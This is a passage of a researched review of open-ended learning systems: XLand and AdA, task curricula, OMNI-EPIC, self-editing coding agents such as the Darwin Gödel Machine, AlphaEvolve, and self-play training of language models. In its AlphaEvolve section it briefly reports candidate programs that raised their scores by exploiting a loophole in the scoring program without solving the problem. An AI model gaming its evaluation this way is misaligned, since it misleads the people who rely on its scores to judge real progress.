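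Training against every earlier champion, instead of only the last, reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77 per cent. This fits Leibo and colleagues' suggestion that, in human culture, a long collective memory lets people build on earlier innovations instead of relearning the same things. In Core War, though, programs trained with this kind of memory also converged on one all-purpose style of play. They became more general within the game as new behaviour became rarer.

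Some researchers hope that language models can widen the search. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), language models write and revise the competing strategies, so a single revision can introduce a quite different approach. But *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) says that existing methods for training language models themselves through self-play do not sustain learning for long.

*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with agents built on a pretrained model, one hider against one seeker. The agents see rendered images, act by writing short programs, and after each round of five games add notes on what they learned to use in the next. Hiders built shelters by round 4 (20 games) and seekers climbed ramps by round 10 (50 games), compared with 25 million and 100 million games in the 2019 experiment. The paper warns against treating this as a measure of efficiency, because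 pretraining had already given the model knowledge of tools and shapes, while the 2019 agents started from nothing. The training data may even have included descriptions of the earlier experiment. Prior knowledge let the agents reach both strategies in far fewer games, but the 2019 agents had already found them.

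## XLand and AdA: billions of generated tasks

Hide-and-seek and Go each have one set of rules, so even a long autocurriculum teaches an agent a single game. XLand, a simulated 3D environment from DeepMind, varies the game as well as the opponents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained in XLand that could play games they had never seen. In 2023 a successor called AdA learned to discover hidden rules by trial and error.

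### Worlds, goals and games

An XLand world is a grid of tiles at different heights, some joined by ramps. It contains movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Up to three players see the world in first person and can carry objects. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or sends an object or another player back to its starting place after three seconds. A 9-by-9 grid has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

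A goal combines simple relations, such as holding an object, seeing a player or being near something. A player might meet its goal either by holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or by seeing an opponent. The player earns 1 point for every time step in which its goal is met, up to 900 in a two-minute match. A game consists of one goal for each player, and the goals may agree, conflict or be largely unrelated. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay unseen.

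Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 basic relations can produce more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. This number overstates the variety, because every game uses the same few kinds of object and the same controls. Agents experience only a tiny fraction of the games. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million distinct tasks and 200 billion training steps.

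### Task selection and generations

Like POET, the training program rejects tasks that are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from. It tests each proposed task by having the agent and a player that acts at random each play it ten times. It keeps the task only if the random player does badly and the agent usually beats that player but rarely scores very high. One possible setting would reject any task on which the agent ever scored more than 450, or failed even once to beat the random player by 2 points.

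Thresholds that help a beginner may hold back a better player, so Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, the program replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds.

They repeated this process for five generations. At the start of each new generation, agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also became one of their opponents and partners. In the first two generations, agents earned a special reward for alternately making their goal true and false, which encouraged them to explore by changing things. Later generations earned the ordinary points.

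To check whether new generations were necessary, Stooke and colleagues kept the fourth generation running alongside the fifth. The fifth pulled ahead even when both had trained for the same time. Slow progress in a single run may therefore come from the state of the network, even if many useful tasks remain. However, the fifth generation also had an extra, stronger player to practise with.

### Why the scores are percentiles

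Average points would be a misleading measure of general ability because some games offer far more points than others. Here is an invented example with five games.

| Game | Best known score | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 (100%) | 480 (60%) |
| 2 | 600 | 600 (100%) | 360 (60%) |
| 3 | 100 | 0 (0%) | 60 (60%) |
| 4 | 50 | 0 (0%) | 30 (60%) |
| 5 | 20 | 0 (0%) | 12 (60%) |

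The specialist averages 280 points and the generalist about 188, although the specialist fails completely at three of the five games. Instead of averaging raw scores, Stooke and colleagues divide each score by the best known score for that game, sort the results and take the percentiles from 0 to 50. The specialist's median is 0 per cent and the generalist's is 60 per cent. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at every one of these percentiles and strictly better at one or more. Because this comparison ignores the upper half of the results, an agent cannot make up for widespread failure by excelling at a few games.

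### What the XLand agents could do

The test set had 11,746 tasks, made from 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each played with seven different sets of co-players. After two generations, the best agent scored at least one point in 91 per cent of the tasks, but its 10th percentile was 23 per cent. After five generations, these figures had risen to 95 and 82 per cent. The remaining tasks, such as forcing an unwilling opponent to hold an object, were impossible for people too.

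An agent needs only one point out of 900 to count as scoring in a task, so scoring in every possible task is less impressive than it sounds. The percentiles are more informative, but they only compare the agent with a fixed group of earlier agents, some of which had trained only on simpler games. That is why the final agent's median could be 112 per cent.

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including Capture the Flag and some challenges that training could never have produced. The agent averaged 585 points out of 900. In one world without a ramp, it threw objects around until a slab landed against a ledge, then froze the slab and walked up it. This could be tool use or a lucky result of throwing objects around. The agent failed when it needed several ramps to climb several floors. It also walked into chasms it could not escape, a danger that never occurred in training.

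The evidence on strategic competence is similarly mixed. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent during training and had them play hide-and-seek against one another. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking, although training had never included the game. But in a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, the opponent always went for yellow, and the agent stole the opponent's sphere rather than deliberately picking the colour that beats yellow. In another task, the co-player followed the agent, which had to lead it onto a particular floor. The agent learned to do this only after 30 minutes of extra training on that task.

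Half an hour of extra training of this kind also raised the agent's score on a selection of the hand-made tasks from 39 to 77 per cent of the maximum, while a new agent given the same half-hour of training reached 9 per cent. General training had therefore taught the agent things it could reuse, even on tasks it could not immediately solve.

### AdA and hidden rules

AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, gets several attempts at an unfamiliar task, whereas the XLand agents had to cope with one at the first attempt. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added rules to XLand that transform objects. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a purple cube might replace them both. When some or all of the rules are hidden, AdA has to experiment, and a wrong combination may destroy an object it needs.

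Each attempt, or trial, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets but AdA keeps its memory. In training, it had between one and six trials at each task, so it got more reward if it remembered what it had tried. During testing, its network weights stay fixed, so any improvement from one trial to the next comes from memory.

In one task, AdA must hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube from a certain pair of objects, while another destroys those objects. With one or two trials, AdA tries different combinations and sometimes ends up unable to make the cube. With more trials, it finds the right pair and then fetches the objects by a shorter route.

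AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. The main curriculum kept an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA's predictions of its own reward were least accurate in the last trial. Large errors in that trial, after AdA has had time to discover the rules, suggest that it is still playing badly. A new task entered the archive only if its error was larger than the smallest error already there. As AdA improved, the archived tasks became more complicated, for example by having more rules, although nobody had programmed the curriculum to seek complexity.

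Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. It scored higher with more trials on over 80 per cent of them, and the biggest gain came with the second trial. But it did not seem to plan its experiments around the number of trials it had. Its first-trial score was the same whether it had one trial or eight, whereas an agent that planned ahead might give up some early reward to learn more. Bauer and colleagues say AdA's behaviour may be the best policy for these tasks or a flaw in the training.

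The researchers also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-made tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls. Their median score and AdA's rose at about the same rate with more trials. The human players reported lag, so the rates are a more reliable comparison than the scores.

AdA solved some tasks that people could not, probably because those tasks required very fine control. People could solve a task called Spacer Tool that AdA could not. The player must bring two objects together by pushing them with a third, because lifting or touching either one destroys it. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Neither extra training on the hand-made tasks nor a demonstration by a human expert helped AdA solve Spacer Tool. Demonstrations did help with simpler tasks, such as finding an object at the end of a short route.

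### Tests of scale

Bauer and colleagues varied the size of AdA's Transformer (the part of the network that holds its memory), the length of that memory, the number of training tasks and the complexity of the worlds.

| What varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer size | 6 to 265 million parameters | Larger was better after equal numbers of training steps |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 time steps | Longer was better |
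| Number of tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | More was better, especially for the larger of two networks |
| Complexity of worlds | One empty room or 4,000 varied worlds | Larger networks kept improving only in the varied worlds |

Larger networks and longer memories helped most when AdA had many trials, and on the tasks where it scored lowest. But larger networks need more computation to run. When Bauer and colleagues gave every size the same total computation, performance peaked at about 57 million parameters. Size still helped when they counted only the computation used for learning, so they suspect that inefficient software inflated the total for the largest networks.

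The test of complexity bears most directly on plateaus. In the empty room, performance began to fall once the Transformer had more than 42 million parameters, while in the varied worlds it was still rising at 75 million. The number of tasks does not explain this difference, because the room had as many games as the varied worlds and slightly more starting arrangements. The result suggests that a simple environment can limit what a larger network gains, but the evidence is thin. The decline in the empty room rests on a single network size, 57 million parameters. The two groups of agents had also learned from different teachers at the start of training, and Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the teachers from that of the environment.

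To save computation, they ran each of these comparisons from only one random starting point, or seed. They justified this by training a small version of AdA from five seeds. The median scores of these runs had a standard deviation of at most 0.04 on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. This is reassuring for small networks in varied worlds, but scores might vary more between seeds for larger networks or for networks trained in the empty room.

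The training method mattered as much as size. AdA began by imitating a smaller, already trained agent for four billion steps. A network with 265 million parameters did better than one with 23 million when it had this teacher, but worse when neither had one. An experimenter who had left out the teacher might have concluded that larger networks do not help.

### Did AdA reach a plateau after a month?

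Hughes and colleagues use AdA as their example of a system with a finite horizon. The artifacts are copies of the agent saved during training, and the observer is a person who tries to predict what the agent will be able to do next. They say novelty starts to plateau after about a month because the richness of the tasks and the size of the network are limited. They cite the AdA paper for this but present no curve.

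The AdA paper does not report such a plateau. Its main single-agent run took about five weeks, one for the teacher and four for AdA itself, and Bauer and colleagues say AdA "had not reached convergence" by the end. In separate tests of Transformer size, they say improvement had slowed for all the networks, but none had converged. The paper plots score against training time only for side experiments, such as comparisons of curricula, and none of these curves measures how well an observer can predict the agent's next abilities.

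The month may just be the length of the run, because the published results cover only AdA's four weeks of training. Four of the eight people who wrote the 2024 paper also worked on AdA, so they may know of unpublished results. The published results show a slowdown, but even a flat curve might only mean that the score had saturated, because Bauer and colleagues score AdA against a version of it given extra training on the same test tasks.

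The two causes that Hughes and colleagues suggest are plausible, since more tasks, more varied worlds and larger networks all raised scores. But these experiments compared agents after a set amount of training, and didn't test whether more tasks or a larger network would restart a run that had levelled off. A third possible cause is that the network learns poor internal representations early in training and never fully recovers. When Bauer and colleagues trained a new network to imitate a partly trained one of the same size, the new network overtook its teacher, even when they added the teacher's experience to the new network's total. A third network improved again, but by less.

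AdA did reach a clear plateau on a much shorter timescale, and its cause is better understood. Agents trained with up to six trials per task stopped improving after about 13 trials in testing. Bauer and colleagues then trained agents with up to 24 trials and four times the memory, which kept improving over episodes of more than 30 minutes. Extending the memory without adding trials did not help.

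### Curricula against random sampling

A curriculum that selects tasks at the limit of an agent's ability should delay a plateau, provided it can identify those tasks. AdA's curriculum and a simpler filter like the one in the original XLand both clearly outperformed random sampling from the same pool. In the 2021 XLand experiments, removing the filter cut the 10th percentile score by about 65 per cent.

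Later tests in other environments were less favourable. Many curricula, including those of ACCEL and AdA, prioritise tasks with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. The best possible score is usually unknown, so these curricula estimate regret from errors in the agent's predictions of reward. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common estimates on a simulated robot that had to find its way past obstacles. The estimates often gave high priority to mazes the robot had already mastered. When four robots shared a maze, none of the existing curricula did better than random sampling.

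Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler score. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the task's learnability is

p(1 − p).

A task scores 0.25 if the agent solves it half the time, 0.09 if the agent solves it nine times in ten, and 0 if the agent always or never solves it. This score describes a single task at one moment, and differs from learnability as Hughes and colleagues define it. Their program tests the agent on thousands of random tasks, keeps those with the highest scores, and trains the agent on a mixture of these and new random tasks.

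With groups of robots, this method beat both random sampling and the older curricula. It also won on XLand-Minigrid, a much simpler, two-dimensional relative of XLand, when given the same computing time as the older curriculum. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success, and the new method did better only when each was tested on its own worst mazes. A curriculum that used the true regret on solvable mazes did about as well as the new one, so the older curricula did worse because their estimates of regret were poor. The formula works only for tasks that an agent either solves or fails.

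These results are compatible with AdA's. Nearly all random XLand tasks may be useless to a learner, in which case even a rough filter would help a great deal. Random mazes may more often be at about the right difficulty. But the benefit of a curriculum evidently depends on the environment.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that choosing tasks by regret can halt learning even when regret is known exactly. Suppose that some tasks hide a prize worth 1 point behind one of two identical doors. An agent with no clue can only guess, so it averages 0.5, while a player who knew the right door would score 1. The regret is 0.5, and practice cannot reduce it. If the agent's regret on every maze is 0.3, a curriculum that always picks the task with the highest regret will keep choosing the door tasks, although the agent can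 improve only on the mazes. Beukman and colleagues found that learning stagnated early under such a curriculum but continued under a refined version that also improves the agent on the remaining tasks.

Work on better curricula continues. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds current estimates of regret insufficient and proposes another, which improved every curriculum method it was tried with. *TRACED* (2025) describes methods that add a bonus for novelty or use a generator like those used for images to create tasks with high regret. Creating tasks matters because a curriculum like AdA's can only replay tasks that random sampling has already found, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes.

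### Beyond XLand

The held-out results are strong evidence of generality within XLand. The agents handled thousands of new combinations of world and game, and AdA also handled new rules. But most test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and even the hand-made ones used the same objects, relations and controls. Performance became unreliable when a task required something that training had rarely or never included, such as pushing one object with another or avoiding a chasm. Neither paper tested its agents outside XLand, so their success is only weak evidence that they could learn a card game, or even a video game with different controls.

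Google DeepMind has since tried a broader range of worlds. NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* describes SIMA 2, a 2025 agent that can navigate and solve problems in several 3D virtual worlds. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at NYU, called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system to play many games had not succeeded. He called playing in real time from images alone "hard mode".

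DeepMind has also placed SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates an explorable scene from a written prompt. Such a model could supply far more varied surroundings than XLand's tiles and blocks, which might remove one of the suspected limits on AdA. But XLand's simulator can check exactly whether a sphere is near a cube, while a video model produces only images. Something else then has to judge whether the agent has succeeded, and its mistakes become errors in the reward.

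SIMA 2's successes are harder to interpret than AdA's because it is built on Gemini, a pretrained model. The same is true of the pretrained agents that played hide-and-seek. To find out whether generated worlds themselves make agents more general, researchers could repeat AdA's test of complexity. They could train agents of several sizes in a narrow set of generated worlds and in a wide one, then test them all in games unlike either set.

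## Language models that invent tasks and rewrite programs

Tierra varies programs at random and POET varies obstacle courses at random, which makes many of the variations useless. A language model can propose variations that make some sense, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing and code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea to Evolution through Large Models, a system in which a model trained on code supplied the mutations. Later systems store the results in an archive and usually use a test outside the language model to decide what works. The model's weights stay fixed, so all improvement comes from the search.

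### Judging what is interesting

Curricula like AdA's choose tasks an agent can still learn from. In a very large space of tasks this isn't enough, because an agent can keep learning trivial variations forever, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Formulas for interestingness have not solved the problem, because programs that maximise them find pointless ways to score well. *OMNI* (2023) instead uses a language model to predict which of the learnable tasks people would find interesting. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone, but the system could only choose from a narrow, predefined range.

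Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, removes most of this restriction by writing each task as computer code. Maxence Faldor and colleagues tested it with a simulated wheeled robot that can drive, turn and jump. In each round, the program picks an archived task at random and retrieves the most similar ones, including some that the robot failed to learn. A language model uses these to propose a new task in words. It then writes code for the simulated world and the reward, with up to five attempts to fix code that doesn't run. Another call to a language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. Otherwise, the robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from its policy for the most similar task it has solved.

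In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. OMNI-EPIC then proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. When the robot failed on an obstacle course, OMNI-EPIC proposed one with fewer obstacles.

Enhanced POET can only generate terrain for a walker to cross, while code can also describe doors, conveyor belts and other robots. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that OMNI-EPIC is still not "Darwin Complete" in Clune's sense, because every task must run in the same physics simulator.

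### How far OMNI-EPIC ran

The longest run lasted 200 iterations but involved no training, as the program assumed that the robot could solve every task. Starting from three simple tasks, the program proposed clearing a construction site, waiting at tables in a busy restaurant and rescuing someone from a two-storey building. The proposals were varied, but the run did not test whether a robot could learn to carry them out.

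Faldor and colleagues had the resources for only five short runs with training. In the run described in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the filter rejected one as uninteresting. They measured progress with a version of ANNECS, POET's count of solved courses, that includes only tasks that a language model classifies as interesting. The count was still rising when the runs ended, but a couple of dozen tasks are too few to reveal a plateau. The two versions of POET accumulated solved courses at similar rates at first, and one of them stopped only much later.

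In the ablations, Faldor and colleagues removed either the archive or everything meant to make tasks interesting. Both changes significantly lowered the count. This comparison is biased towards the full system, because a language model both filters its tasks and decides which of them count. In a fairer comparison, they embedded each task's description and code, divided the embedding space into bins, and counted how many bins each version filled. The full system filled significantly more, although superficial differences in wording or code can also raise this number.

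The test of success is not fully independent either, because a language model writes the code that checks whether the robot has completed a task. The 50 participants in a study agreed with the code's results 72.7 per cent of the time. If the participants were right, more than a quarter of the results were wrong, and the count could rise because of tasks the robot had not solved.

These experiments provide no evidence of generality, because each task has its own specialist policy and Faldor and colleagues did not test the policies on other tasks. They also provide no evidence of strategic competence. One proposed task was a one-on-one football match, but it came from the run without training, so no policy learned to play it.

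### Agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar search to the agents themselves. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests on programming tasks instead.

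Each agent consists of a frozen language model and code that gives the model tools and instructions. The first agent has only a command line and a simple file editor. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive, and a separate language model analyzes the parent's failures and suggests one improvement. The parent then makes this change to a copy of its code. Because the copy will use the new code when it edits itself later, an agent that is better at programming should also be better at improving itself. Every modified copy that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

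The chance that the system picks an agent as a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + n) × 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. Here is an invented archive of three agents.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 37.5% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 44.7% |
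| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17.8% |

Agent A is the best programmer, but B is more likely to become a parent because nobody has tried to build on it yet. Even C has a reasonable chance.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tested versions of the system with parts of the method removed.

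| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most, because without it one bad edit hampers all later ones. Self-modification mattered less, since the system kept about 60 per cent of its gains when the original agent made all the edits, although those gains tapered off quickly. The difference is probably not due to chance, because three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But the full system also used more resources, costing about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the version without self-modification.

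The Polyglot scores in the table are somewhat inflated, because the best of many agents on 50 tasks probably owes part of its score to luck. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

### Whether the curve flattened

The SWE-bench run shows no clear plateau. The best agent's line of descent included drops in score at iterations 4 and 56, but later descendants set a new record after each drop, so progress continued into the last third of the run. The run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would bring further gains.

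The frozen language model was probably one limit on performance. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent a newer model, its score rose from 50 to 59.5 per cent without further search. The starting agent scored only 19 per cent with the newer model, so the evolved code was needed to take advantage of that model.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other benchmarks and language models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent. With two other language models, it beat the starting agent on Polyglot by little more than one point. All these tests are programming tasks without an opponent, so they can't show broad generality or strategic competence.

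Higher scores are also weak evidence of novelty. The agents learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best one. These changes were useful but would hardly surprise an engineer who builds coding agents.

### Successors in 2026

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that turns an agent's failures into a suggested improvement is fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this step part of the code that agents can edit. The new system matched the old one's gains in programming and also worked in other domains. Over 100 iterations, its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent. Part of this rise was trivial, since the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format.

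The procedure for making improvements also worked in a new field. The researchers took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their improvement procedure, and used them to improve a program that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median score rose from 0 to 0.63 in 50 iterations, while the original procedure produced no improvement in the same number. The evolved agents had developed methods that are useful in many fields, such as recording which changes had worked.

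This advantage did not keep growing. When the transferred agents could go on modifying their improvement procedure, they reached 0.64 after 200 iterations, which was not significantly different from the 0.61 reached by a system that started afresh. Zhang and colleagues note that gains become harder at higher scores, and say that their results do not establish unbounded or accelerating improvement.

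Other successors try to make better use of the archive. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that separate branches waste much of their diversity on short-lived variants, and its system lets groups of agents share their experience. Its agents solved 71 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7 per cent for the best earlier method of this kind. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares archived agents to work out what to change. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of clades, each consisting of an agent and its descendants.

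*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that accepts changes by reasoning about the code instead of testing each candidate on tasks. In one run, the score rose from 81.7 per cent after the first accepted change to 86.7 per cent at the end, with temporary drops after two of the changes in between.

Most of these systems can change how they work but not what counts as better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external standard. It reserves "open-ended" for systems that also change the standard. The Darwin Gödel Machine is not open-ended by this definition, and its score cannot rise above 100 per cent.

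### AlphaEvolve and fixed scoring programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, shows both the power and the limits of a fixed standard. The user describes a problem and supplies a simple starting program, and language models propose changes to it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a scoring program, usually also supplied by the user, runs each candidate and gives it a number. The method has found many new mathematical constructions, but it can go wrong if the scoring program has a loophole. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes candidates that raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of data, without solving the problem.

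Even with a perfect scoring program, a search has less left to find as the score nears its maximum. One standard problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports 2.63598 both for its own system and for another competitor. If these results are close to the best possible, further search on this problem can barely improve the score, however inventive the language model is.

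*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Each run spent 100 iterations on a mathematical or programming problem. The typical pattern was "jackpot-then-flat", a sudden gain followed by a long stretch without improvement. In half of the runs on programming problems, the best program had appeared by about the middle of the run. The best program was typically only four generations from the starting program, so most of the search had gone into branches that did not lead to it.

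About 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of the repeated lines may have been routine code that many programs need. But another test suggests that the later stages of the search on mathematical problems produced few new ideas. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, with 24 trials each. Thirteen of the 15 programs then matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

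A search might run out of new ideas because the language model's knowledge is limited. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that supplements the model's knowledge with outside research. On a problem of predicting the properties of molecules, evolution from the model's own knowledge raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797, then stalled. With outside research, it reached 0.815. The experiment does not show how long new information would keep improving the score.

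### Whether fixed training data rule out open-endedness

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues argued that a foundation model trained on fixed data is not open-ended for any observer who can model those data. The model could learn from the data only because they contain a pattern, and once the observer has learned that pattern too, only randomness remains unpredictable. The model may still seem open-ended to people, because nobody can remember everything it has learned. Hughes and colleagues also allow that a model might keep recombining ideas in new ways if something outside it checks whether the results are valid.

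The Darwin Gödel Machine has such a check. An observer with an exact copy of its language model could work out how likely each edit is, but not which edits will pass the tests. The test results determine what the archive contains and therefore what the model will propose next, so knowing the training data is not enough to predict the whole process. The argument about fixed data applies to a language model by itself, and does not rule out open-endedness in a system that combines the model with an archive and outside tests. But the experiments do not establish open-endedness either, because they are short and measure scores instead of how well an observer could predict later agents.

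Hughes and colleagues also predicted that improvement from scaling up models on passive data alone would "soon plateau". The enormous progress AI had made by late 2026 does not refute this, because the leading companies were also training their models by reinforcement learning, which gives a model new experience from its own attempts. They may have added this training because passive data was bringing smaller returns, or only because it was a cheaper way to improve their models. A proper test would need a model of current size trained only on passive data.

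A later result has weakened another part of their case. They cited planning problems as an area where foundation models struggled to produce solutions that were both new and correct. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). Models with this additional training may still have limits, but they can make discoveries that are not in their data.

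### A batch of discoveries or an open-ended stream

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three preprints the next day because of a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

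A collection this large is impressive evidence of ability, but not yet of open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness for a sequence, but the manuscripts came out together and mostly answered separate prompts, so they have no obvious order in which later results build on earlier ones. The model also worked through a given list of problems, which would eventually run out. To continue indefinitely, the process would need a source of new problems worth solving, which OMNI-EPIC tries to provide automatically.

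Some of OpenAI's later work does look more like a sequence. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes a method from OpenAI's October release that computes the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in slightly fewer than n log n steps. In November OpenAI proved that the minimum number of steps, in the standard model of such computations, is about n times the square root of log n, according to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026). The second result went much further than the first, but it settled the question. An open-ended sequence would have to keep moving on to new questions as it settled old ones.

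Whether people can learn from such results is a separate question. In September 2026, a few weeks before the manuscripts appeared, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, a solution is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want.

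This concern corresponds closely to learnability for human observers. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true or what might follow from it. The Xena Project noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer could check. This makes those papers reliable, but it doesn't necessarily help people learn from them.

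People can still learn from an AI discovery after it has been made. Earlier in 2026, the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Tao observed that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. Mathematicians could therefore confirm it immediately and then study where it came from.

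The Fields medallists' declaration is an expert judgement about the purpose of mathematics, not a measure of how much anyone learned. An experimenter could measure learning by giving some mathematicians half of the October manuscripts to study, then asking them to predict the methods used in the rest. If they did no better than equally qualified colleagues who had read none, the collection would fail the learnability test for them, even if every proof were correct.

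## Language models trained on problems they set themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine searches with a language model whose weights stay fixed. Other researchers retrain the model on problems it sets. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, attempts each one several times. A checker marks the answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both copies, rewarding the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder problems, so the loop could in principle continue indefinitely. Most of these loops, however, improve for a while, level off and then get worse.

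### Absolute Zero: checking answers by running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to set problems and to solve them. Each problem consists of a short Python program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. When it writes a program, it sees only half of the examples, and the program must work on the other half too. The only problem that Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

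The proposer takes a few earlier problems as input and tries to generate a different one. Python runs the new program to find the correct output, and later checks the solver's answer. If the solver succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1. This formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver almost always gets wrong, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty.

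They tested three sizes of a model already trained on code, using coding and mathematics problems written by people.

| Parameters | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

On tests that resembled the training problems, the smallest model appeared to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger models kept improving. Training the proposer made surprisingly little difference. With a general-purpose model of 7 billion parameters, the full method averaged 46.8, and a version that trained only the solver averaged 45.4. A version whose proposer saw no earlier problems averaged 43.8.

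### R-Zero: checking answers by majority vote

Python can't check the answer to most questions, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treated the solver's most common answer to each question as correct. It trained two copies of a model in turn, one as proposer and one as solver. In each round, the proposer wrote 8,000 mathematics questions and the solver answered each one ten times. The solver trained only on questions where three to seven of its ten answers matched the most common one.

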